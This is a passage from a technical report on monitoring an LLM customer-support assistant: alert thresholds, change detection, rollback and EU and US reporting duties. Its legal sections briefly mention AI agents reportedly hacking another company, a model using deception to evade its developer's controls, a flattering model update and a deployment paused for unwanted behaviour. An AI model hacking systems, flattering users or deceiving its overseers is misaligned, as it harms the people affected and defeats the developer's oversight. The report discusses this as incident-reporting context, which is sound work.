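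threshold = share of budget × length of period / length of long window

Losing 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour gives a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4, which also appears in *Burn rate alerts*, Splunk's documentation for its commercial monitoring product. A page interrupts someone immediately, even at night, while a ticket waits for the next working day.

| Long and short windows | Threshold | Budget used | Alert | Failures needed under a 99.9% objective | Bad answers needed under a 95% objective |
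|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour and 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page | 1.44% | 72% |
| 6 hours and 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page | 0.6% | 30% |
| 24 hours and 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Ticket | 0.3% | 15% |
| 3 days and 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Ticket | 0.1% | 5% |

### Why a 95% objective needs more than burn rates

As the last column shows, a 95% objective allows so many failures that a support assistant that got every answer wrong would have a burn rate of only 20. Google points out that with a looser target of 90%, the one-hour page can never go off, because it requires 2% of the budget to be used in an hour and a complete outage uses only 1.4%.

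The next table applies the rules to the retailer's assistant, which normally gets 4% of its answers wrong. The table assumes even traffic and an accurate, immediate score for every answer.

| Share of answers that are bad | Time until a page | Time until a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 50% | 3 hours 23 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| 20% | Never | 4 hours 30 minutes |
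| 8% | Never | 18 hours |
| 4.96% (January's refund fault) | Never | Never |

When the failure rate doubles from 4% to 8%, only the three-day rule triggers an alert. The three-day average takes 18 hours to rise from 4% to the 5% threshold, and by then customers have received 30,000 extra bad answers.

The retailer's objective covers 28 days instead of 30, which lowers every threshold by about 7%. The three-day rule would then fire at 4.67% bad answers, and the refund fault would trigger it after about two days. It would be unwise to rely on this alert, because an error of one percentage point in the LLM judge's specificity would move the corrected failure rate by more than the gap between normal service and the threshold.

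The judge also flags some answers by mistake, which raises the share of answers it flags on a normal day to 6.1%. If the retailer used this raw rate in the burn-rate formula, the three-day ticket alert would always be on. The retailer should either correct the rate first or raise the threshold to about 6.9% of answers flagged, which corresponds to 5% of answers being bad.

Staff marks are too few for the short windows. At 500 a day, there are about 21 in an hour and fewer than two in five minutes. Google describes the same problem in a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% objective. One failed request uses 13.9% of the month's error budget and triggers a page immediately. (The chapter gives the burn rate as 1,000, but a 10% error rate divided by the allowed 0.1% is 100.) Google's suggested remedies include artificial traffic, though successful artificial requests can hide real users'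 failed requests if the operator counts them together.

A CUSUM running on the same judge marks would detect the rise to 8% in about three and a half minutes instead of 18 hours, even with a threshold that keeps false alarms at least four weeks apart on average. The retailer should therefore add change detection wherever a decline it cares about would leave the burn rate below 6, the lower of the two paging thresholds. With a 99.9% availability target, a burn rate of 6 means that 0.6% of requests are failing, so burn-rate rules are usually enough. With a 95% quality target, the same rules page someone only after a severe decline, when at least 30% of answers are failing.

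After a detector has gone off, the burn rate can still help decide how quickly to respond. When 8% of answers are bad, the burn rate is 1.6, which would use up a full 30-day budget in almost 19 days. Judged by the budget alone, the fault can wait until tomorrow, but the urgency also depends on what is wrong with the 40,000 extra bad answers a day.

### Two false alarms a day

Detectors are cheap to add. Five measures for each of 40 slices already make 200 of them. If each gives a false alarm on 1% of days, the team receives two false alarms a day, or 60 in a 30-day month. Suppose the assistant develops one real fault a month and the detectors catch it 80% of the time. The precision of the alerts, the share that are true, is:

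0.8 / (0.8 + 60) = 1.3%

Checking the false alarms at half an hour each takes 30 hours a month, or nearly 38 hours for every real fault found. The retailer might gladly accept that workload to stop a serious fault. The greater danger is that people who have found nothing 75 times in a row stop looking. If they ignore half of all alerts, the team responds to only 40% of real faults.

Adjusting the detectors alone would raise precision to 50% only if each one gave a false alarm no more than about once in 20 years. Combining milder measures works better. The second check in the next table uses a fresh batch of scored answers, and it confirms 95% of real faults and only 5% of false alarms.

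| Change | False alarms a month | Real faults caught a month | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0.80 | 1.3% |
| Thresholds that make false alarms ten times rarer | 6 | 0.80 | 12% |
| Automatic second check | 3 | 0.76 | 20% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.76 | 72% |

Higher thresholds delay detection, so the second row holds only for faults that last long enough for the detectors to catch them. The second check removes false alarms due to chance. It doesn't help if the judge has become stricter, because the judge will make the same mistake on the fresh batch.

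False alarms were the most commonly discussed pain point in the interviews with machine-learning engineers behind *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). Some teams silenced alerts, at the risk of missing real declines. One engineer ignored most alerts and guessed that 90% "aren't immediate". The 90% may include correct alerts that can wait until morning, so it isn't an estimate of the false-alarm rate, but it is a good argument for sending more tickets and fewer pages. On-call shifts lasted 7 or 14 days, and one interviewee's team dreaded them.

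*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) repeats some of the same accounts, so it is not independent evidence, but it adds a disagreement. Experienced engineers preferred to see every alert and filter them by eye. They felt that someone who knew how the system usually behaved could learn something about its health even from a false alarm. That is plausible, but seeing every alert doesn't help new colleagues on call, who in one engineer's words "don't know where to look".

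One company in those interviews was building a model to filter alerts by how often engineers had acted on the same type before. The retailer should be careful with this idea, because its 200 detectors together give less than one true alert a month, which is about one per detector every 20 years. A filter that learned from each detector's history would have almost no data, and could easily start hiding the refund detector's alerts before its first real fault. Pooling the histories of similar detectors would give the filter more data.

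Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners from 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and again found alert fatigue, along with difficulty setting thresholds. Interviews and surveys like these show that alert fatigue is common, but not what share of alerts are false. Each team has to measure that share by recording the outcome of every alert.

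### Grouping, severity and owners

A single fault can set off many alerts. In Google's example, a fault that uses 10% of the budget in five minutes also meets the conditions of the slower rules, so it triggers three notifications unless the system suppresses the extra ones. If the retailer's model provider has problems for an hour, detectors for all 40 slices may go off together. Software can group alerts that start within a few minutes of each other and share a model version, harness version or server region, so that the person on call receives one message that lists them.

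Grouping alerts can hide a separate fault that begins while the provider is having problems, because its alerts end up in the same list. Once the main fault is over, the retailer should check which detectors are still raised and reopen their alerts. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists two problems that existing approaches have not solved: merging related alerts and telling urgent alerts from those that can wait.

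Google sorts requests into five classes by importance and applies one set of targets to each class, and it advises against setting separate windows and thresholds for each of a hundred services. The retailer could similarly use severity levels that reflect the harm to customers as well as the number of bad answers.

| Level | Example | Alert | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sends a stranger someone else's order, or most answers are wrong | Page at any hour | Suspend the tool or the assistant first, then investigate |
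| 2 | Answers about refund periods are all wrong | Page during the day and evening | Restrict the topic within an hour of confirming the fault |
| 3 | The overall failure rate has risen from 4% to 5% | Ticket | Investigate on the next working day |
| 4 | Customers are asking about different things | Chart only | Mark extra answers on the topics that have grown |

January's refund fault belongs at level 2 even though it stays within the overall error budget.

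Every alert also needs a named owner, with a deputy for nights and holidays. If an alert goes to a shared chat channel, everyone can assume somebody else is dealing with it. The owner must be able to suspend a tool or undo a release without first finding a manager, because at level 1 the delay would do more harm than an unnecessary interruption. The people who can fix the cause may work elsewhere, so the retailer needs a contact for each part of the system: the prompt, the harness, the help pages and the provider's account team.

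The alert message can save a lot of time, so it should contain the affected slice, a few of the bad answers, the changes made in the past day and a first step to take. Practitioners in the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues wanted monitoring tools to recommend ways to resolve problems, and a short written procedure provides some of that guidance without new software.

### From the alert to the cause

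At 14:04 on a Tuesday, the CUSUM on the judge's marks goes off. The estimated failure rate is about 8%, twice its normal level.

The owner first checks that the judge hasn't changed by having it rescore its fixed set of old answers, and the results match last week's. Staff then mark 200 random answers from the past few minutes and find 16 bad ones, compared with the eight they would expect on a normal day. If the assistant were healthy, fewer than one sample in 100 would contain that many, so the decline is almost certainly real.

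Next she looks for the slice of traffic behind the rise. Software compares the flag rate by topic, language, conversation length, model version, harness version and server region. Most slices look normal, but the judge is flagging 37% of answers to customers with more than 20 past orders, compared with 6% for everybody else. These customers account for a tenth of the traffic. After correction for the judge's mistakes, 44% of their answers are bad, enough to explain the whole rise. If the gap were smaller, she would have to check the result on fresh answers, because among hundreds of slices a few always look bad by chance.

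She then compares the timing and the slice with a log of recent changes.

| Time | Change | Part of the system | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | New page about delivery charges | Help pages | Those who ask about delivery |
| Tuesday 09:30 | Shorter greeting | System prompt | Everyone |
| Tuesday 13:15 | Provider moves traffic to another region | Infrastructure | Unknown |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Model receives only the 20 latest orders | Harness | Those with more than 20 orders |

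Only the harness change fits both. To test this explanation, she replays 50 of the bad conversations with the old harness. She also replays them with the new one, because a model may get a question right on a second attempt by luck. If most of the answers are right with the old harness but not with the new one, the harness change is clearly the cause.

Quick detection makes it much easier to find the change that caused a problem. If the retailer makes ten changes a day, an alert that arrives after 18 hours leaves seven or eight possible causes, while one that arrives after four minutes rarely leaves more than one. A log that placed complaints and changes side by side might have helped Anthropic suspect its August 2025 load-balancing change sooner.

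Many teams don't keep such a log. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations, mostly in banking, financial technology and online shopping. Six of the groups systematically recorded statistics about their models' predictions. Two kept a map of how data moved through the system, and only one recorded versions of the rules that turned predictions into decisions. Without such records, people have to match error messages across systems by hand, contact the teams that supply the data and ask specialists what might have happened.

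Leest and colleagues also distinguish the engineer, who sees a fault as something like a failed job or corrupted data, from the specialist, who sees it as a change in the outside world. The retailer's log should cover both views by listing policy changes, promotions and carrier strikes alongside software releases and changes to the judge.

Entries for the provider will often be missing. Rao and colleagues write that participants in the NIST workshops reported a lack of shared information about model components and incidents. The retailer can subscribe to its provider's status notices and add the dates when its own hourly probability checks detected a change in the model.

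Tools offer limited help with this work. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found only a few approaches that directly support tracing a fault across components. Sentry, a monitoring company, reports that its product speeds up incident resolution by 20 to 30%, but they cite this as an example of a vendor's claim without a formal evaluation.

### Roll back, reroute, restrict or pause

The owner doesn't have to understand a fault fully before limiting the damage. She has four main options.

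| Response | When it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the previous version | The operator's own recent change caused the fault | Customers lose the improvements in that release |
| Reroute requests to another region, model or provider | The fault is in one group of servers or one supplier | The substitute may work badly with the same prompt and tools |
| Restrict a topic, tool or group of customers | The fault affects a known slice | Staff have to handle those customers |
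| Pause the assistant | The harm is serious, or nobody knows how far it extends | Everyone loses the service |

For the truncated order histories, a rollback is the obvious choice. It takes minutes, and the new harness saved only a little money.

January's fault calls for restricting the system's answers about refund periods until somebody corrects the help page. A fixed message stating the new 14-day period would deal with most of the 10,000 daily questions at almost no cost. Sending them all to staff would fill more than 100 eight-hour shifts a day if each took five minutes. Reliable fallbacks like the fixed message, and a tested switch to turn them on, have to be in place before a fault occurs.

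A pause is easiest to justify while few people depend on the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused an internal deployment after it observed unwanted behaviour that its earlier evaluations had not captured, and later restored limited access with added monitoring.

Once a restriction is in place, live traffic can no longer show whether the underlying problem has gone. If the assistant has stopped answering refund questions, there are no refund answers to mark. Participants in three of the focus groups held by Leest and colleagues described this effect, in which a system's own intervention hides the outcome the team needs to observe. The retailer can test the repair with probes, then reopen the topic to a few customers and mark every answer they receive before reopening it to everyone.

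### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

In a staged rollout, the operator sends a small share of traffic to a new version, measures the results and increases the share if they are acceptable. The retailer might go from 1% of traffic to 10%, 50% and then 100%. Some operators begin with a shadow test, in which the new version processes live requests but customers see only the old version's answers.

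Uber has published one of the fuller accounts of this practice. In the first half of 2025 it added safeguards to Michelangelo, a machine-learning platform that serves up to 15 million predictions a second. As Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* explains, a new model goes through these steps:

1. Uber tests the model on past production data.
2. The model runs in shadow on live inputs. More than 75% of critical online uses had this step, and the company planned to reach 100% by the end of 2025.
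3. The model receives a small slice of real traffic.
4. If error rates, response times or processor use pass a limit, the platform automatically restores the last version known to work.
5. After full release, monitoring continues, and in high-risk cases the platform can block further releases until engineers have resolved the problem.

Engineers can also compare results by region or by the program that sent the request, which helps them find which requests are affected. Uber reports that declines that used to last for days are now detected within hours. In its account, Uber gives no underlying figures and doesn't state how often the automatic rollback was mistaken.

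Measures of the service's health trigger that rollback, so it would miss most of the failures in Anthropic's and OpenAI's postmortems. Lowering Claude Code's reasoning effort in March 2026 would even have looked like an improvement, because answers arrived sooner. Uber's default shadow test looks for shifts in a model's predictions, which may or may not be harmful. Uber acknowledges that generative systems also need measures such as relevance, policy compliance and the rate of invented facts. The retailer would have to compare the share of bad answers from the old and new versions of its support assistant.

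Running both versions at the same time makes this comparison more reliable than one between this week and last week. A carrier's strike or a stricter judge affects the results for both groups of customers, so it largely cancels out. The retailer should randomly assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise one conversation could switch back and forth between versions, and a fault that builds up over a long session might never appear.

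The harm prevented by first releasing a new version to a small share of traffic depends on how long a decision takes. If the new version doubles the failure rate to 8%, the retailer's CUSUM needs about 2,400 judge marks to detect it. That takes three and a half minutes at full traffic and nearly six hours at 1%, but customers receive about 95 extra bad answers either way. If staff need a day to confirm the fault, a full release produces 40,000 extra bad answers and a 1% release produces 400. Google gives a similar example for a 99.999% objective, where a total outage uses up the month's error budget in 26 seconds, but an outage affecting 1% of users takes 43 minutes to do so.

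Each stage has to last long enough for the fault to appear. Claude Code's caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a 30-minute trial could not have exposed it. A small stage also can't show whether rare harms have increased. One day at 1% produces 10,000 answers, of which one would normally be seriously harmful. If a new version doubled that rate, the retailer would expect two and couldn't tell the difference. For rare harms, it has to rely on fixed tests and replayed conversations before the rollout starts.

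An automatic rule will sometimes reverse a good change. If the retailer makes 20 harmless releases a month and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the rule will reverse one a month on average. Uber accepts this risk in Micro Deploy, its tool for releasing ordinary software. The tool stops a release when it detects an anomaly, often before all the servers have the new version. A false alarm during a rollout does little harm, because most customers still have the old version and engineers can try again the next day.

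A mistaken rollback may do more harm after the rollout than during it. The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* said that too many false alarms lowered overall accuracy, because a simpler backup model might give worse predictions than the one it replaced. It makes sense to let software undo a release during the rollout, and to leave the decision to a person once the new version has served everyone for weeks.

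### When rollback does not work

Rollback depends on three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: the operator's own change caused the fault, the previous version is available, and that version is sound.

January's refund fault came from outside the assistant, so every earlier version of the prompt and the model would have given the same wrong answer. A new kind of attack or a fault on the provider's servers can also make every version fail. In these cases, the retailer could waste hours restoring one earlier release after another. Replaying a few bad conversations through the previous version before restoring it would show within minutes that a rollback won't help.

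The previous version may also be unavailable, because providers withdraw old models and operators remove their own. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* explains that many older models received no traffic but still slowed the servers during restarts, so the company began to retire them automatically. Automatic retirement should exempt the last good version. The retailer should keep that version ready to run and send it some probes every week, since a prompt and harness that worked with the order system in March may no longer work with it in October. Keeping every old version would be too much work. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described maintaining many versions as a burden that false alarms had made worse.

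An old version can have its own faults. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it restored a March version that was reportedly already too flattering. A rollback may also remove a security fix that shipped in the same release, so the retailer could stop the poor answers but leave customers' addresses exposed. Smaller releases reduce this risk because engineers can undo one change without undoing the others. The log should also record which releases contain fixes that a rollback must not remove.

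A rollback changes only future answers. By the time the retailer restores the old harness on Tuesday afternoon, some customers have already acted on wrong information, and an agent may have paid refunds it should have refused. Staff can use the telemetry that helped find the fault to identify the affected conversations, then write to those customers and correct what the assistant told them.

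## Legal duties to monitor and report

The retailer chose to monitor its support assistant, and its contract with the supplier includes no guarantees about the answers. The law determines whether anyone must look for a decline or report one to an authority. This section compares the rules using one test case, in which the share of acceptable answers falls from 96% to 91% for three weeks and nobody is injured. At a million answers a day, customers receive 1.05 million more bad answers than usual. The retailer's CUSUM for an 8% failure rate would detect the decline after about 390 marked answers, which is less than a day's sample.

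### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its most detailed monitoring duties on high-risk systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as lifts, and others have uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as screening job applicants. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The retailer is probably both, since it built the assistant around a model it bought. But answering questions about parcels and refunds is not a listed use, so the high-risk duties don't apply to the assistant, regardless of the quality of its answers.

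These duties would apply to a similar chatbot that an employer buys to interview and filter job applicants. *Article 72*, published on the European Commission's website, requires the chatbot's provider to set up a monitoring system based on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the chatbot's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or elsewhere, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the chatbot still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the chatbot interacts with other AI systems.

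Waiting for complaints would not satisfy Article 72, but the article doesn't specify a metric, a sample size or how often to check. It requires only that the monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

Under Article 26, the employer too must monitor the chatbot, following the provider's instructions, and must pass relevant information back to the provider. Reporting matters because the employer may be the only one who learns that the chatbot rejected a well-qualified applicant.

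### When the duties begin

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU's main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table lists the new dates, along with those for general-purpose models, which the Omnibus did not postpone.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
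| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, including older ones |

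Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026. The Omnibus did not explicitly postpone them, and they belong to a different chapter from the rules it delayed. But the delayed rules include the one that determines which systems are high-risk, so the most natural reading is that the two articles have little practical effect until the later dates.

Many systems will remain outside the rules even then. If a system is already on the market when the rules begin, the rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design, unless it is intended for public authorities. The same applies to later copies of the same type and model. A recruitment chatbot first sold in November 2027 could therefore lose accuracy for years without coming under Article 72, because a fall in accuracy is not in itself a change in design.

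### When a decline becomes a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

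The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. It also treats a system as malfunctioning if it fails to achieve the performance stated in its technical documentation. If the recruitment chatbot's documentation states that 96% of its assessments are correct, a fall to 91% is a malfunction. The provider must report the fall only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

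Discrimination is the most likely of those harms in recruitment. Under the draft, the fundamental-rights clause covers only large-scale infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The draft is not entirely consistent about scale, because an earlier passage gives wrongly refusing one person a loan as an example of indirect harm.

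A provider cannot tell from an average alone whether it has to report. A five-point fall in the average could affect all applicants equally, or it could be a 50-point fall for an ethnic group that makes up a tenth of them. The second case might well be reportable, but the provider would discover it only by checking results for each group. The deadline for a report runs from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that never checks may therefore never face a deadline, although it could be in breach of Article 72.

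The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists similar deadlines, which match those in the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Event | High-risk system | General-purpose model, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
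| Widespread infringement that is also a serious incident | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harms | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are the maximum time allowed. The provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first. A deployer that finds a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

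Article 73 could also complicate a rollback. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The European Commission counts software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among these alterations. An engineer who overwrites the faulty version with last week's could therefore destroy evidence. It would be safer to save the faulty version and its logs, send a short initial report and then roll back. This can all happen within an hour if someone has prepared the report form in advance.

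### General-purpose models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the one behind the retailer's assistant. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Article 55, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate those risks, protect the model against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice adds progress reports every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

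Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, including how providers monitor their models after release.

Providers had already been reporting some incidents. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the Commission about hacking by their AI models before the incidents became public. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers OpenAI's incident, an attack by its agents on the company Hugging Face, reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

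These rules concern large-scale danger, so they would not normally cover the test case. For example, a model provider might have to investigate if the worse answers included help with weapons, but not if they only contained wrong refund dates.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines mainly by the very large amount of computing used to train them. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

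The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as help with a weapon that could kill more than 50 people;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

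Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone has suffered harm. It also depends on monitoring more than the other triggers do, because a developer that doesn't examine its model's behaviour in use is unlikely to notice the deception.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also concerns severe harm from frontier models. Its triggers are similar to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline makes a quick internal decision more important, since a developer may need most of that time to establish what its model did.

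Neither state's law requires developers to report ordinary declines in quality. The misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025 lasted 30 days and affected many users, but a similar fault today would not count as a critical safety incident under California's law. The retailer has no duties under either law because it doesn't develop frontier models.

### US federal agencies

Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its strictest practices apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. A chatbot that decides whether someone qualifies for a benefit could meet this definition, but one that gives office opening hours probably would not.

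Agencies must test an AI system before deploying it for a high-impact use and monitor it afterwards. Monitoring should detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system and changes in how people use it. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply unless an official grants a waiver.

If the benefits chatbot got five points worse, the agency's monitoring should reveal it. But M-25-21 doesn't set an accuracy threshold, and an agency that found the decline would not have to report it to an outside regulator by a fixed deadline. It would have to correct the problem or stop relying on the chatbot.

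### Medical devices

Medical-device law is much older than the AI Act and can require a report before anyone gets hurt. If a chatbot advises patients whether their chest pain needs an ambulance, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days.

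In the test case, some of the extra bad answers might tell people having heart attacks to wait until morning. The manufacturer would probably have to report the malfunction even if every such patient had ignored the advice and survived. It would not have to report errors that concerned only the chatbot's opening hours.

The FDA has recommended more monitoring of AI performance in use than it has required. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers plan how they will monitor AI devices after release, but such guidance is not binding. In September 2025 the agency invited comments on which metrics and data to use, how to detect a decline, and what should trigger further investigation. That request created no duties either, but the FDA can require monitoring of a particular device as a condition of allowing its sale.

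For medical devices, the EU's AI Act leaves most reporting to the Medical Device Regulation and adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. Article 88 of that regulation is the closest match to the test case. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks and may lead to unacceptable danger. Manufacturers must specify in advance how they will decide whether an increase is significant and what period they will measure it over.

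### The test case under each rule

The table assumes that each high-risk rule already applies. "Silent" means that the rule does not require anyone to look for or report the decline.

| Rule and system | Must someone try to detect the decline? | Must someone report it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, the retailer's assistant | Silent | Silent |
| EU AI Act, recruitment chatbot | Yes, by a method the provider chooses | Only if it leads to a listed harm, such as large-scale discrimination |
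| EU AI Act, general-purpose model with systemic risk | Only if it affects a systemic risk | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Silent | Silent |
| M-25-21, benefits chatbot | Yes, if the use is high-impact | Not to an outside regulator |
| FDA rules, chest-pain chatbot | No general duty to measure accuracy, but the manufacturer must investigate complaints | Yes, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
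| EU Medical Device Regulation, chest-pain chatbot | Yes, through the manufacturer's surveillance plan | Yes, if the increase in errors is significant and dangerous enough |

These rules therefore don't require most companies with an ordinary chatbot to monitor it or report problems. General consumer law may still hold the retailer responsible for false statements about refunds, but it doesn't require the retailer to sample 500 answers a day.

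### Flexible duties and missing metrics

The original AI Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template because, according to its preamble, providers need the flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisation. There is a good technical case for this. A recruitment chatbot and a lift controller fail in different ways, and a compulsory metric could lead providers to monitor what the template requires instead of the ways their own systems fail.

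One objection is that a regulator can hardly enforce a duty to monitor well if nobody agrees on what good monitoring is. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) is a law-firm commentary on the NIST report by Rao and colleagues. Gauci sees a gap between what the AI Act requires and what current techniques can deliver, and calls for harmonised standards and clearer guidance on monitoring plans.

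A weak monitoring plan could look respectable. If the recruitment chatbot's provider checked 50 random assessments a month and raised an alarm at five or more errors, it would have a documented method with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. It would also miss a fall in accuracy from 96% to 91% more than half the time, even if the whole sample came from the weeks when accuracy was lower. Under a duty that requires only "proportionate" monitoring, an inspector would struggle to prove that 50 was too few.

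A regulator could still judge monitoring plans without a common metric. It could let each provider choose its own measure, but require it to state the smallest decline its monitoring can reliably detect and how long detection would take. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation already works partly this way, because manufacturers must commit to a method before they see the results. The provider with 50 checks a month would then have to admit in writing that it could easily miss a five-point fall, and the inspector could ask whether that is acceptable for a system that decides who gets a job interview.
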